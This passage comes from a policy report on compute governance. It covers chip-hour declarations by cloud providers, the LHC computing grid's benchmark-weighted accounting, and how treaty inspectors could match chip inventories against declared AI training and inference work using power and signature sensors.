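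|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.0 × 10^24 | 2,137 |
| 40% | 9.4 × 10^24 | 1,603 |
| 50% | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1,282 |
| 100% | 2.3 × 10^25 | 641 |

Raising the default from 30% to 50% increases the declared total by two-thirds and puts this customer over the limit, even though its usage has not changed. The real total could be well outside that range. If the customer answers queries at 5% utilisation, it performs 1.2 × 10^24 operations, about a sixth of the 30% estimate, but training a model at 57% takes 1.3 × 10^25, nearly twice that estimate.

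The default also affects whether customers want their provider to measure utilisation. A default of 30% would understate an efficient customer's compute, giving that customer a reason to avoid measurement, while a default of 60% would overstate most customers' compute and give them a reason to allow it. A regulator that wants good data should choose a default near the top of the realistic range.

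A default multiplies the hours on each type of chip by a fixed number. The result is a total of performance-weighted chip-hours in a different unit, with no added information about what the customer did. Readers could easily mistake this total for a measurement, so reports should show the chip-hours, the peak rate and the default beside it.

Idle time can cause another error, because the main formula counts only active seconds, while the fallback uses billed hours, which include idle time on reserved chips. If the customer's 1,500 chips were active for 6.1 million of the 6.57 million hours, the fallback would give a total about 8% higher than the main formula at the same utilisation. The rules would have to specify whether the default is an average over active hours or over all billed hours.

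Next, the provider adds up the chip-hours used by all of a customer's jobs and compares the total with the billed hours. In this example, 470,000 billed hours have no matching job, most likely because reserved chips stood idle. If the jobs' total exceeded the billed hours, an auditor would have more to investigate, because the customer might have used free credits or interruptible machines that the provider reclaimed early, or the provider might have left part of the lease off the bill.

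This check uses chip-hours because an ordinary bill for rented machines doesn't include operations. The job records it compares with the invoices must come from a separate source. If a provider reconstructs the jobs from the invoices, the totals will always match.

Finally, the provider reports each customer's total to the bureau or to accredited auditors twice a year, with supporting records. That is too slow to stop a large training run. At 34% utilisation, 60,000 H100s can complete three training runs of 10^26 operations in half a year. Providers could report chip-hours monthly at little extra cost, since many already bill monthly.

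The provider carries out all four steps itself, so the procedure is closer to self-reporting than to an audit, despite its name. Avellar and Grunewald rate its effectiveness as medium and acknowledge that the mechanisms they propose generally rely on documents that companies could falsify. They would like accredited auditors to take on some of the bureau's work, but the United States doesn't yet have a system for accrediting them. Such auditors could choose customers at random and compare the provider's logs and invoices with the payments it received.

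The same logs could also help enforce the November rule. They record how many chips a customer had at each moment, so the provider could calculate the highest capacity it supplied as well as the total chip-hours.

### Old chips and new ones

Because raw chip-hours count every chip equally, a customer can upgrade its chips without crossing a reporting threshold. Over 90 days, 450 A100s and 450 Rubins each supply 972,000 chip-hours, although the Rubins' 16-bit peak is almost thirteen times as high. Neither would reach a threshold of one million GPU-hours per quarter.

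This is easy to fix as long as the reporting rule doesn't itself depend on a raw total. A declaration can list the hours for each chip model on a separate line, much as the exchanges have separate contracts for the H100 and B200. A reader who wants a single total can multiply each line by the chip's rating and add the results.

Separate lines also make old declarations easier to reuse. If the parties later change the ratings, a provider that declared only a weighted total has to recalculate it. If the provider declared 972,000 A100-hours instead, anyone can apply the new ratings without asking for more data. This is one of the best arguments for chip-hours, because the ratings that governments use have changed several times and will probably change again.

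Chip-hours set an upper limit on how much computation a customer could have performed, but they can't show what the customer did with the chips. For example, a customer with 100,000 H100-hours can't have performed more than about 3.6 × 10^23 16-bit operations on those chips, even at their peak rate.

### When the provider and customer cooperate

Customers can't alter billing records, but this offers little protection if the provider will alter the records for them. Heim and colleagues expect the incentive to report falsely to be strongest when the provider and the AI developer are the same company or close partners, because both benefit when the developer makes rapid progress. Their examples are Google, which builds data centres for its own AI products, and the ties between OpenAI and Microsoft and between Anthropic and Amazon. They would also count a company's internal use, so that the company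 couldn't avoid reporting by claiming to have no customer.

Chip-hours make this kind of fraud harder because the total is fixed. If a provider owns 10,000 chips and hides a lease of 1,000 for 90 days, it has to account for 2.16 million chip-hours in some other way. It could report them as idle, but power readings might contradict that. If it assigned them to another customer, an auditor could ask that customer for its bills.

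This protection depends on a complete inventory, because a provider that conceals the 1,000 chips altogether can conceal their hours too. Heim and colleagues suggest a registry of chip sales and transfers, spot checks and a scheme for whistleblowers. They also raise the possibility of licensing cloud providers, which would let a government punish false reports by withdrawing the licence. Invoices between independent companies offer some protection, because the provider would also have to explain the customer's payments to its accountants. There may be no payment to trace when one part of a company provides compute to another.

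### Customers who use several providers

A customer can stay below a reporting threshold by dividing its work among providers. Suppose the threshold is 10^25 operations in half a year and the default utilisation is 40%. A customer that leases 1,000 H100s from each of four providers is counted as using about 6.2 × 10^24 operations at each, so none of them reports it, even though the four leases total 2.5 × 10^25 operations.

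Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud providers share information about customers, much as banks exchange warnings about suspected fraud. This would work only if the records named each buyer's ultimate parent company. But providers are also competitors, and a rival could learn a lot about a company's plans from its chip-hours. If a government office collected the records and added them up, providers would not need to see one another's customers.

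International sharing would be harder. Heim and colleagues point out that the European Court of Justice struck down two successive arrangements for transferring personal data to the United States. They suggest that allied countries could each collect reports on their own companies and exchange some of the information. A treaty could instead require each state to declare only total chip-hours by customer and chip model, and let it keep the underlying bills at home.

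Even if providers shared their totals, they would take time to detect a customer that moves from one provider to the next. Suppose a developer splits the 57-day run on 60,000 H100s among three providers in turn, for 19 days each. Each provider supplies about 3.3 × 10^25 operations, a third of the 10^26 threshold. But if each provider also estimates the rate, as Heim and colleagues recommend, it can identify a customer with 60,000 chips on the first day.

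Those 60,000 chips have a combined peak rate of about 5.9 × 10^19 OP/s, below the 10^20 OP/s threshold that the 2023 US order set for reporting clusters. To catch this developer, a regulator would need a lower threshold and would need to know the highest number of chips each customer had at any one time.

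## Benchmark-weighted hours: how the LHC computing grid adds up mixed hardware

Particle physicists already add up hours on processors of many models and ages. The Worldwide LHC Computing Grid (WLCG) pools computers for the experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator near Geneva. It has about 1.3 million processor cores in 164 data centres (Szczepanek, Giordano and colleagues, 2025, *Optimisation of ATLAS computing resource usage through a modern HEP Benchmark Suite*). Most of the processors are ordinary central processing units (CPUs), and each country buys its own.

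The LHC computing grid records usage in performance-weighted hours, counted per CPU core instead of per AI chip. The performance rating, unlike TPP, comes from a benchmark, a standard set of programs that people time on different computers.

### Pledges and deliveries

Countries share the cost of the experiments, partly by supplying computing. Giordano, Barbet and colleagues (2023), in *HEPScore*, explain that costs are hard to compare because each country has its own way of buying and running machines. The grid compares the computing delivered instead:

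computing delivered = processor time × benchmark score

A site with several types of server reports an average score, weighted by the number of each. The grid publishes the totals every month and sends them to the funding agencies.

A pledge is a rate in benchmark units, so multiplying it by the hours in a month gives a target. *ALICE-USA Computing Project Status Report* (Chakaberia, 2026) gives figures for two US laboratories that serve the ALICE experiment, Lawrence Berkeley and Oak Ridge. Each laboratory's pledge is 58,400 units, or 43.4 million unit-hours in a 31-day month. Oak Ridge supplied 2.88 million core-hours in one month at 11.5 units per core, which is 33.1 million unit-hours, or 76% of its target.

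"Processor time" can mean either CPU time, which counts only the seconds when a core is working, or wall-clock time, which also includes waits for data. Until April 2015, the grid compared CPU time with a reduced pledge, which was 85% of the full figure for the main centres and 70% for the next tier. *Comparison of accounting and pledges for Tier1 sites* (Flix, 2016) explains that the grid then dropped the reduction but kept using CPU time in its monthly reports, so a site could supply everything it had promised and still appear to fall short. Flix proposed using wall-clock time instead. A cloud provider would have the same problem if a declaration counted only the seconds when its customers' software kept the chips busy.

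Even wall-clock time can miss some capacity. Flix notes that a job needing 12 gigabytes of memory may block six cores yet appear in the accounts as a one-core job. The sites and experiments Flix consulted wanted to count everything a job blocks. For AI leases, that would mean counting a whole chip when a customer fills its memory but barely uses its arithmetic units.

### From HEP-SPEC06 to HEPScore23

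In the 1980s, CERN's benchmark used physicists' own programs. Valassi, Alef and colleagues (2020) recount in *Using HEP experiment workflows for the benchmarking and accounting* that these programs later grew too large to package, so physicists turned to benchmarks from SPEC, a nonprofit standards body. In 2009 the grid adopted HEP-SPEC06 (HS06), a set of seven SPEC programs, mostly from other sciences. Its scores closely matched the speed at which test machines ran physics software. Only about 10% of operations both in HS06 and on CERN's own computers were floating-point, so a peak floating-point rate would have been a poor guide to performance.

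Physics software then began to need more memory, moved from 32-bit to 64-bit programs and increasingly ran on several cores at once. Valassi and colleagues report that some applications ran up to 20% faster or slower than HS06 predicted. SPEC retired the underlying suite in 2018, but its replacement ranked machines so similarly to HS06 that it had the same fault. Each site would also have had to buy a new licence.

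By then, software containers, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run, had made it practical to package physics programs again. HEPScore23 (HS23), released in April 2023, contains seven workloads from five experiments. The workloads include simulating collisions and reconstructing particles from detector signals. Each runs three times, and the whole test takes about 3.5 hours on CERN's reference server. Repeated tests on Intel, AMD and ARM processors agreed to within 1%. The workloads have equal weight, so ATLAS and CMS, which supplied two each, have more influence than the other experiments. Giordano and colleagues tried other weights and found little difference.

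### Changing the unit without rewriting old pledges

The grid had first planned to retest existing machines, calculate a conversion factor for each site and restate past usage. It dropped this plan once it became clear that sites would not do the retesting (Andreeva and Coveney, 2022, *Deployment HEPscore from the accounting perspective*). Many sites had also reported only the product of hours and score, which would have made their records harder to restate.

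The grid instead scaled HS23 so that the reference server, which has an Intel processor from 2021, got the same score as under HS06. It then treated one HS06 unit as equal to one HS23 unit everywhere, so old pledges kept their numbers and only the label changed. Sites use HS23 for new machines and can keep the HS06 scores of old ones. If old and new machines share one entry point, WLCG's *Deployment of HEPscore in production from the accounting perspective* (2023) recommends that the site average the scores, weighted by capacity, and label the result HEPScore23.

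One-to-one conversion is accurate only for machines similar to the reference server. Older processors tend to score lower on HS23 than on HS06, and newer ones higher. For processors from 2012, Szczepanek and colleagues use a ratio of 0.7, so their HS06 scores overstate their HS23 performance by 43%. Paolini (2023), in *Deployment of the new benchmark HEPscore23*, notes that sites with modern machines may retest them to show higher consumption in the accounts. Sites with old machines have no such reason to retest.

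Suppose two sites, North and South, each pledge 90,000 units for a 30-day month. North's processors date from 2012, while South has recent ones that score the same on both benchmarks.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Cores | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Declared score per core | 10 | 20 |
| Core-hours supplied | 6.6 million | 3.3 million |
| Unit-hours delivered | 66 million | 66 million |
| Share of pledge | 102% | 102% |
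| Score per core if retested with HS23 | 7 | 20 |
| Share of pledge after retesting | 71% | 102% |

Raw core-hours would make North's contribution look twice as large as South's. The declared scores make the two equal but still give North too much credit. If North retested its processors, its whole site would be rated at 70,000 units, and it couldn't meet its pledge even by running every core all month.

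### Errors in scores and in hours

Until recently, the grid had no direct way to check the scores that sites declared. Szczepanek and colleagues built one for ATLAS, using the system that distributes the experiment's ordinary work to send HEPScore23 as a job to every queue (a group of machines that takes jobs together) every four hours. Over about a year, they ran 187,000 tests at 139 sites, which took only 0.06% of total running time.

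There was enough data to compare declared and measured scores at 72 sites. Even allowing for a 25% margin of error, 32% of them had large discrepancies. Outdated scores were a major cause. Administrators had created 80% of the queues by copying older ones, and 50% had inherited the old score. One group of ARM servers ran almost twice as fast as declared. Across all the sites, though, measured performance was only 6% higher than declared, because many of the errors cancelled out. That may be accurate enough for sharing costs among countries, but a regulator examining one customer's lease can't rely on errors at other sites to offset an error in that lease's declared score.

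The recorded hours can also be wrong. For the month in which Oak Ridge missed its target, Chakaberia compares the ALICE experiment's own monitoring with the grid's central accounts. They agree to within 5% for Oak Ridge, but for Berkeley the monitoring shows 10.7 million core-hours and the central accounts show 33.5 million. Together, the two laboratories delivered 166% of what they owed according to the monitoring, or 426% according to the central accounts. In October 2025 the monitoring showed more hours at Berkeley than the central accounts did, 2.5 million core-hours against 0.5 million, according to ALICE-USA (2025). A better benchmark wouldn't fix this, because nearly all of the gap is in the hours.

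Comparing CPU time with wall-clock time can catch some accounting errors. Flix and Letts (2018), in *2017 accounting issues*, looked for months in which a site's CPU time equalled or exceeded its wall-clock time, which would mean that its cores never waited. They found such figures in 4.2% of the monthly records, at 6 of 71 sites. Faulty records used to go unnoticed for long periods and could take months to correct. Site administrators now check the data before each monthly report, according to WLCG's *Grid Accounting*, but each site checks its own figures.

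The word "core" is ambiguous because many processors can present each physical core to software as two virtual ones. In *Accounting errors and where to find them*, Chekrygina found that the dashboard for IRIS, a British computing network for science, had added physical and virtual cores together. The totals looked reasonable, and users thought they included only physical cores, so in some cases IRIS risked buying twice as much hardware as it needed. AI chips raise the same problem when one provider counts packages and another counts dies.

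### Rating GPUs

A single score works best when the machines are similar. WLCG's *Report on Value of non-traditional resources* notes that the grid had assumed the machines sites offered were basically equivalent. That assumption fails for GPUs, because some physics programs run much faster on them and others can't use them.

How much faster an H100 is than an A100 depends on the program. For *GPU Benchmarking for HEP Workloads*, Darmora and Hofsaess rented machines with both chips and ran three physics programs. The H100 was 2.6 times as fast as the A100 on one, 1.48 times on another and 1.22 times on the third. By TPP, it should be 3.2 times as fast. Even the 2.6 figure is inflated, because the A100 had reached its 300-watt power limit while the H100 was drawing about 590 watts.

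The program with the smallest gap, an ATLAS simulation, also needs CPU cores to feed work to the GPU. Its speed levelled off at about 64 CPU threads per GPU. With all four GPUs running, the H100 machine had enough cores for only 48 threads per GPU and the A100 machine for 40, so the score depended partly on the machine's CPU cores.

Di Girolamo and Letts (2025), in *WLCG Open Technical Forum #6 Introduction*, suggest rating a machine by adding its CPU score to its GPU score, since keeping both fully busy at once is very difficult. The group that developed HEPScore23 is working on a GPU version and had identified eight workloads by spring 2026, according to *Retour HEPiX Spring 26* (2026), a French summary of a computing workshop.

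Smirnova, Di Girolamo and Letts (2026) report in *WLCG Workshop on Heterogeneous Architectures* that no experiment is yet ready to request or accept GPUs as part of a pledge. The benchmark and accounting need to be in place before summer 2028 for the collider's next run, which begins in 2030. Smirnova and colleagues expect the benchmark to keep changing as physicists learn to make better use of GPUs. GPU use is also difficult to record, because an operating system can't easily track it without the manufacturer's drivers, which differ between vendors and versions (Storetvedt, 2026).

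### A measured score or a specification sheet

Anyone with a chip's specifications can calculate its TPP in minutes. Running HEPScore23 on a server takes an afternoon, which is also little work if a site tests each model only once. Designing the benchmark took more work. Physicists proposed it in 2017 and released it in 2023, with help from software developers, site managers and several experiments. If an AI benchmark also took six years to agree on, several generations of chips would come out before it was ready.

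A TPP rating is also more stable than a measured score, because it changes only when the chip or the legal formula does. *The environmental impact, carbon emissions and sustainability of computing* (2025) reports that HEPScore23 results depend on the server's load and on the settings that control its processor's clock speed. Benchmark programs also go out of date. Giordano and colleagues wanted workloads that would remain stable for two or three years, but the grid used HS06 for fourteen years.

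Both kinds of rating can be tuned. A manufacturer can influence TPP through the chip's design, for example by cutting back one number format and speeding up another. A site can influence a measured score by changing the clock speed or, for a GPU, the power limit and the number of CPU cores that feed it data.

Physicists accept these drawbacks because they need to know how much physics computing a machine can do. The case for benchmarking is weaker for AI, because training a large model consists mostly of the matrix arithmetic that TPP covers. The peak rate is therefore a better guide to training than to physics computing, though it is a worse guide to serving a finished model. A benchmark could include both training and serving, but each party would probably favour a mix that made its own chips look less powerful.

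### What a treaty could borrow

Grid sites have little reason to cheat, and understating a score only reduces their credit. A cloud provider close to a legal limit, or a state that wants its capacity to look small, has a reason to understate and could slow its chips down during a test. The LHC experiments also share their programs with every site, whereas AI companies guard their training software. Inspectors could use openly available models instead, but the results might not match what a leading developer achieves with its own code.

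The grid's spot checks would be more useful to a treaty than its benchmark. An inspector could rent chips as an ordinary customer, as Darmora and Hofsaess did, and run a short test without seeing anyone else's work. A high score would be much better evidence than a low one, because a provider that learned to recognise the test could slow its chips down but could not make them run faster than the hardware allows. If a chip declared with a peak of 300 trillion operations per second reached 400 trillion in the test, the declared figure would be wrong.

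## Matching leases to chip inventories: compute accounting in treaty proposals

A spot check can test a chip's rating, but not whether a state has declared everything its chips were used for. For that, inspectors under an AI treaty would need a total that a dishonest state can't easily change, and a chip inventory supplies one. Every declared chip has 24 hours in a day, and its owner has to account for them:

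chips in the inventory × hours in the period = hours leased + hours used by the owner + idle hours + hours out of service + unexplained hours

Suppose a state declares 100,000 H100s and reports on them for 90 days.

| Line in the balance | Chip-hours (millions) |
|---|---|
| Leased to customers | 120 |
| Used by the owner | 60 |
| Idle | 20 |
| Out of service | 8 |
| Unexplained | 8 |
| Total available | 216 |

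The unexplained hours are those left after inspectors have accepted the other figures. Here they make up less than 4% of the total, but at 50% utilisation they are enough for 1.4 × 10^25 16-bit operations, which is above the EU's threshold for a training run.

Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes how an operator would have to argue that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. This argument gets harder to make as fleets grow, because a violation needs a smaller share of the total. A secret run of 10^25 operations at 50% utilisation takes about 5.6 million H100-hours, which is 26% of what 10,000 H100s supply in 90 days, 2.6% of what 100,000 supply and 0.26% of what a million supply.

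Each line needs its own evidence. Provider logs document the leases, and a power meter can show that a chip stood idle. Inspectors could check that machines with out-of-service chips have no power. If chips arrive partway through the period, the total should include only their hours since arrival.

A declared lease shows who had the chips, which is enough for a treaty that only restricts who may rent them. If a treaty restricts what the chips are used for, customers must also declare what they did with their chip-hours. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues use "compute accounting" to mean comparing the computing available with the declared work and looking for a gap.

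Few treaty proposals contain all the parts needed to match leases to chip inventories. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten surveyed, seven include a registry of chip locations and five include reports of compute use, but only three would have inspectors re-run declared work to check it. Matching also covers only declared chips, so inspectors would have to find any undeclared ones by other means. Epoch AI could not trace 4.5 million frontier chips to an owning company, and it attributes about 1.1 million of those to China.

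### Three methods that use sensors outside the chip

Baker and colleagues set out three methods of compute accounting for inspectors who don't trust the chips' own readings. They would put sensors, such as electricity meters, outside the chips.

| Method | What inspectors measure | What they accept as explained |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Active chip-hours | The hours an efficient operator would need for the declared work |
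| Energy | Operations, estimated from power use | The declared operations, plus an allowance for repeated work |
| Signature | Active chip-hours | Hours when the sensor readings match the pattern of declared work |

Two of the three start from chip-hours, which are much easier to measure than operations. A meter on each server's power supply can show when its chips are active, and cameras and tamper-evident seals can protect the meter. Active chips leave several physical traces, so inspectors could also use other sensors.

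### Turning declared operations into chip-hours

The efficiency method reverses the usual calculation of operations from hardware:

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

The declared operations are those the model needs, such as 6 × P × D for training, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. An H100 can perform at most about 3.56 × 10^18 16-bit operations per hour.

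Suppose a developer leases 20,000 H100s for 90 days, or 43.2 million chip-hours, and declares training runs totalling 6 × 10^25 operations. The number of chip-hours not accounted for by those runs depends on the utilisation that inspectors assume.

| Assumed utilisation | Chip-hours explained (millions) | Chip-hours left over (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 56.2 | None |
| 40% | 42.1 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 33.7 | 9.5 |
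| 60% | 28.1 | 15.1 |

If the developer used the chips only for the declared work, its utilisation was 39%. But at 50% utilisation, it could have finished that work in 33.7 million chip-hours and used the remaining 9.5 million for a secret run of 1.7 × 10^25 operations. Inspectors who assumed 39% would find nothing missing. Inspectors therefore have to assume the highest utilisation the developer could plausibly have reached.

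An honest developer that ran at 39% utilisation would have 9.5 million hours to explain if inspectors assumed 50%. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming the best utilisation achievable in practice (50% is already common in training) rather than the theoretical maximum. Inspectors could also help a developer with lower utilisation reach that level. This would transfer technology to a possible rival, but Baker and colleagues think payment could ease the objection.

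The peak rate also has to match the number format, since the same work would take about half as many hours in 8-bit as in 16-bit. A colluding manufacturer could understate a chip's speed, so Baker and colleagues would compare chips with known models or scan their circuits.

### Checking that the declared work happened

The formula is reliable only if the declared operations are accurate. A developer could invent a training run to explain hours it spent on something else. To prevent this, Scher and Thiergart propose that data centres keep a record of each run, including its data, settings and saved copies of the model from different stages. Inspectors could then repeat short stretches of the run and compare the results.

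Re-running a developer's computations would require a data centre that both sides trusted with the developer's code, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". They estimate that this kind of re-running is one to five years away, but that compute accounting could start in less than a year.

For models that answer queries, inspectors can check a random sample of the answers. If a share p of the records is false, the chance that a sample of k contains at least one false record is:

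1 − (1 − p)^k

With 3,200 samples, inspectors have a 96% chance of catching an operator that falsifies one record in a thousand. They need 32,000 samples to have the same chance of catching one that falsifies one in ten thousand. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) estimates that checking the smaller sample would take about 0.001% of the computing used for a day's queries at a service the size of OpenRouter, which passes users' queries to many companies' models. Checking the larger sample, with much longer texts, would take about 0.16%.

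Inspectors can expose false declarations by sampling, but a secret workload never enters the records they sample. They could find one only through chip-hours or operations that the declared workloads don't account for.

### Operations the model needs and operations the chip performs

In Scher and Thiergart's example, a run is declared at 10^25 operations, but the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. Repeated work could honestly explain the gap, but the extra 5 × 10^24 operations could also be a second, undeclared job. About 1,600 H100s would perform that many operations in 90 days at 40% utilisation.

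Engineers distinguish model operations, which leave out repeated work, from hardware operations, which include it. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) shows that the gap can be small. For a model with 22 billion parameters, utilisation was 41.5% counting model operations and 43.7% counting hardware operations. The developers repeated only selected steps, which makes the ratio of hardware to model operations approximately:

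1 + s / (6 × h)

Here, s is the length of each training text in tokens and h is the model's width. With a width of 6,144, the chips do about 6% extra work on texts of 2,048 tokens and 22% on texts of 8,192.

A developer who repeats the whole forward pass performs eight operations per parameter per token instead of six, or 33% more. The 50% gap in Scher and Thiergart's example would require even more repetition, so an inspector who saw such a gap should ask for the code.

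In a large fleet, a generous allowance could hide a frontier training run. If 100,000 H100s run for 90 days at 40% utilisation, they perform 3.1 × 10^26 hardware operations. If inspectors accept 1.5 hardware operations for each declared one, the operator needs to declare only 2.05 × 10^26 and could use the other 10^26, a third of the fleet's work, for anything. California's rules begin to apply to training runs at about that size. Even an allowance of 5% would cover 1.5 × 10^25 operations.

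Baker and colleagues would therefore keep the allowance low. The strictest version allows one hardware operation for each declared operation. This suits answering queries, when chips normally repeat no operations. In training, however, it would stop developers from repeating operations, a technique that often makes their hardware more productive. Inspectors therefore can't apply the strictest versions of the efficiency and energy methods to the same training run, because the first assumes that the developer trained as efficiently as possible and the second assumes that it repeated nothing.

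Scher and Thiergart also describe a way to avoid the problem. Inspectors could limit the network links between groups of, say, 128 chips so that the groups can answer text queries but can't exchange data fast enough to train a large model together. Every hour on those chips would then be accounted for under a ban on large training runs, no matter how many operations the chips repeated. They estimate that existing equipment could do this within a year. But the limits might block services that handle images or video, and better methods of training over slow links would make them less effective.

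### Estimating operations from power

The energy method needs a total for hardware operations, which Baker and colleagues would calculate by multiplying a chip's power use by the number of operations it performs per unit of energy, and adding up the results over time. The number of operations per unit of energy is hard to determine because it depends on the chip's clock speed, temperature and number format, and on how often the chip fetches data from memory.

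Readings may also fit more than one kind of work. In a simplified example from Baker and colleagues, one server could have performed either 100 operations of job A or 200 of job B, and a second server either 200 of A or 100 of B. An operator could do the 200-operation job on both servers but claim to have done the 100-operation job on each. Baker and colleagues would reject this claim because a sensible operator would have given each server the job it does faster.

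Power readings can leave a lot of computing undetected. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured the energy that Nvidia A100s use for different kinds of arithmetic. Multiplying 8-bit zeros took about a twenty-fifth as much energy per operation as the most energy-intensive 32-bit work. Even within one format, energy use varied by a factor of almost two depending on the numbers used. An operator can therefore run its declared work on numbers that take less energy to process and use the saved energy for something else.

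They demonstrated this with pairs of runs that used the same total energy. In each pair, one run did only the declared work, on numbers that take more energy to process. The other did the same number of declared operations on numbers that take less energy, and added hidden 8-bit work. The hidden work reached 41% of what the chip could have done at its 16-bit peak in the same time.

In theory, the hidden work could reach 116% of the chip's 16-bit capacity, because the A100 is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. In the worst case, the declared work takes up 42% of the chip's time and hidden 8-bit work fills the other 58% at double speed. The meter then can't rule out any hidden work that would fit on the chip. The calculation assumes the best case for the cheater on every unknown, and a real cheater may not be able to achieve them all at once.

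The limit falls to 5.9% if inspectors re-run the declared work, know the chip's clock speed and assume that hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as two pieces of a real language model that Kimpson and colleagues measured. There is not yet a ready-to-use way to confirm the clock speed. The researchers tested single chips and don't offer a limit for a whole data centre. If 5.9% did carry over to 100,000 A100s, it would come to 1.4 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, again more than the EU threshold.

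### Recognising declared work by its electrical signature

Inspectors using the signature method record a chip's power pattern while it does approved work, then check later readings against that recording. Hours in which the readings match count as explained, so inspectors don't need to know how many operations the chip performed.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a version of this on one Nvidia H200. A sensor clamped around the chip's power cable recorded 23.4 hours of current. Kimpson fitted a detector only to recordings of declared work: reading prompts, generating text and idling. Kimpson then tested whether it could detect training disguised in five ways, such as by alternating it with declared work or running both at once.

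The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second readings that contained training. In a continuous test on one chip, it caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among declared queries, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At the same rate, a fleet of 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. One alarm is too few to estimate the false-alarm rate reliably, but inspectors would need that rate to be very low.

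The method depends heavily on the original recordings. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the alarm sounded almost continuously while the chip was idle, so an inspector would notice the mistake. Secret training during the recordings was more dangerous because declared work set off no extra alarms that could have revealed it. Kimpson set the alarm threshold with about 28 minutes of recordings, and adding 90 seconds of training to them made the detector miss the best-hidden training entirely. Inspectors would have to control the recording session and regularly test the detector with known examples of hidden training.

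Baker and colleagues would record the patterns on a trusted cluster instead, which would make tampering harder. But the patterns would have to apply to other chips. In an exploratory check by Kimpson, a short recording from one day flagged 29% of the same work on other days, even on the same chip. Recordings from several days worked much better.

The model in this test had 168 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and the disguises did not adapt to the detector. Kimpson also left out a disguise that had cut the detection rate of other researchers' earlier system to 43%. Even a correct alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an inquiry and may have an innocent explanation. In the balance, the affected hours would count as unexplained until the operator accounted for them.

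One meter for a whole site would be cheaper than a sensor on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models the use of such a meter to detect the regular rhythm that repeated training steps give to a site's power use. In one example, the rhythm is 0.9 cycles per second. An operator could remove the signal by filtering out power changes near that frequency.

### Counting operations inside secured hardware

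A trustworthy counter in each chip would remove most of this guesswork. The most detailed proposal is for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs. These add a second processor to monitor the AI chip and put both in an enclosure that reveals or responds to tampering.

Each chip's count is only part of the total for a model, because thousands of chips pass results to one another. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes attaching a "receipt" to each result that shows how much computing went into it. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe the procedure:

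1. Each chip restarts with an empty memory, a new identity number and a count of zero.
2. Its guard processor adds to the count as the chip works.
3. When the chip sends data to another chip, the guard attaches its list of counts for every chip that contributed.
4. The receiving guard adds any new chips to its own list and keeps the higher count for those already there.

Listing each chip's operations separately prevents double counting. Suppose one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If each chip kept only a running total, the first would add the returning 3,000 to its own 2,000 and record 5,000. With a list, it records 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for the second chip. A list for a million chips would take up only about 30 megabytes.

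A developer could still bring in results from an earlier run and call them ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor vouch for large amounts of incoming data, or that the hardware delay its arrival. With a limit of 10^26 operations per run and a three-month delay between runs, a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10^27.

A lease declaration needs only the first two steps. The provider could restart the chips when a customer arrives and add up their operation counts when the customer leaves. The total would cover everything the customer ran, so the provider would not need to estimate utilisation. But the procedure works only if the guard can count its own chip's operations. Petrie and Aarne suggest reading the chip's built-in counters, scanning its instructions or estimating from power use. Estimating from power use reintroduces the problems that Kimpson and colleagues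 measured.

The proposal aims for deployment by 2027, using parts such as modified network cards that engineers could add to existing chips. Building the guard into new chips would take longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate that secured chips would displace older ones in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work, or between 2030 and 2034 if one started now.

A review a year later, Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), was no more optimistic about on-chip counting, rating it "requires R&D", a category for plausible ideas without working prototypes. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the hardware to spread. The H100 already has counters for operations, but its makers designed them for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined cheat. The review rates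 cloud providers' records of chip-hours as deployable now.

### What uranium inspectors can weigh

Inspectors can do similar accounting for uranium enrichment. A plant's capacity is measured in separative work units, which express the work needed to split uranium into a richer product and a poorer waste. Making one kilogram of 5% enriched uranium from natural uranium takes about 7.9 units if the waste contains 0.25% uranium-235. A plant with a capacity of one million units a year could make about 126 tonnes in that time. If inspectors find 100 tonnes, they can account for about 790,000 units, and the operator has to show that the rest of the capacity stood idle.

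Inspectors can calculate a uranium enrichment plant's separative work by weighing the uranium that enters and leaves and testing its enrichment. They don't need to know how much electricity the machines used. For AI training, 6 × P × D gives a similar figure, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, but inspectors can read only P from the finished model. A model the size of Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, whether it was trained on one trillion tokens or 15.6 trillion. To check a claim of 15.6 trillion, inspectors would need the training data and saved copies of the model from earlier stages, which exist only if the developer kept them.

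## One mixed fleet declared in each unit

The same leases can look large or small depending on the unit. In this invented example, a country has 10,000 A100s, 10,000 H100s and 5,000 B200s. Its cloud providers lease 1,000 A100s to one foreign customer, 1,000 H100s to a second and 1,000 B200s to a third, each for 90 days.

The A100 customer trains a small model at 55% utilisation, the H100 customer answers users' queries at 10%, and the B200 customer trains a large model at 20%. Real workloads have come close to all three figures. The government doesn't know a customer's utilisation unless someone measures it, so one of the five declarations assumes 40% for every customer.

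The A100, H100 and B200 have dense 16-bit peaks of 312, 989 and 2,250 trillion OP/s, and TPP ratings of about 5,000, 15,800 and 36,000. The performance-weighted figures convert chip-hours to H100-hours in proportion to the 16-bit peaks, so an hour on an A100 counts as 0.315 H100-hours and an hour on a B200 as 2.275.

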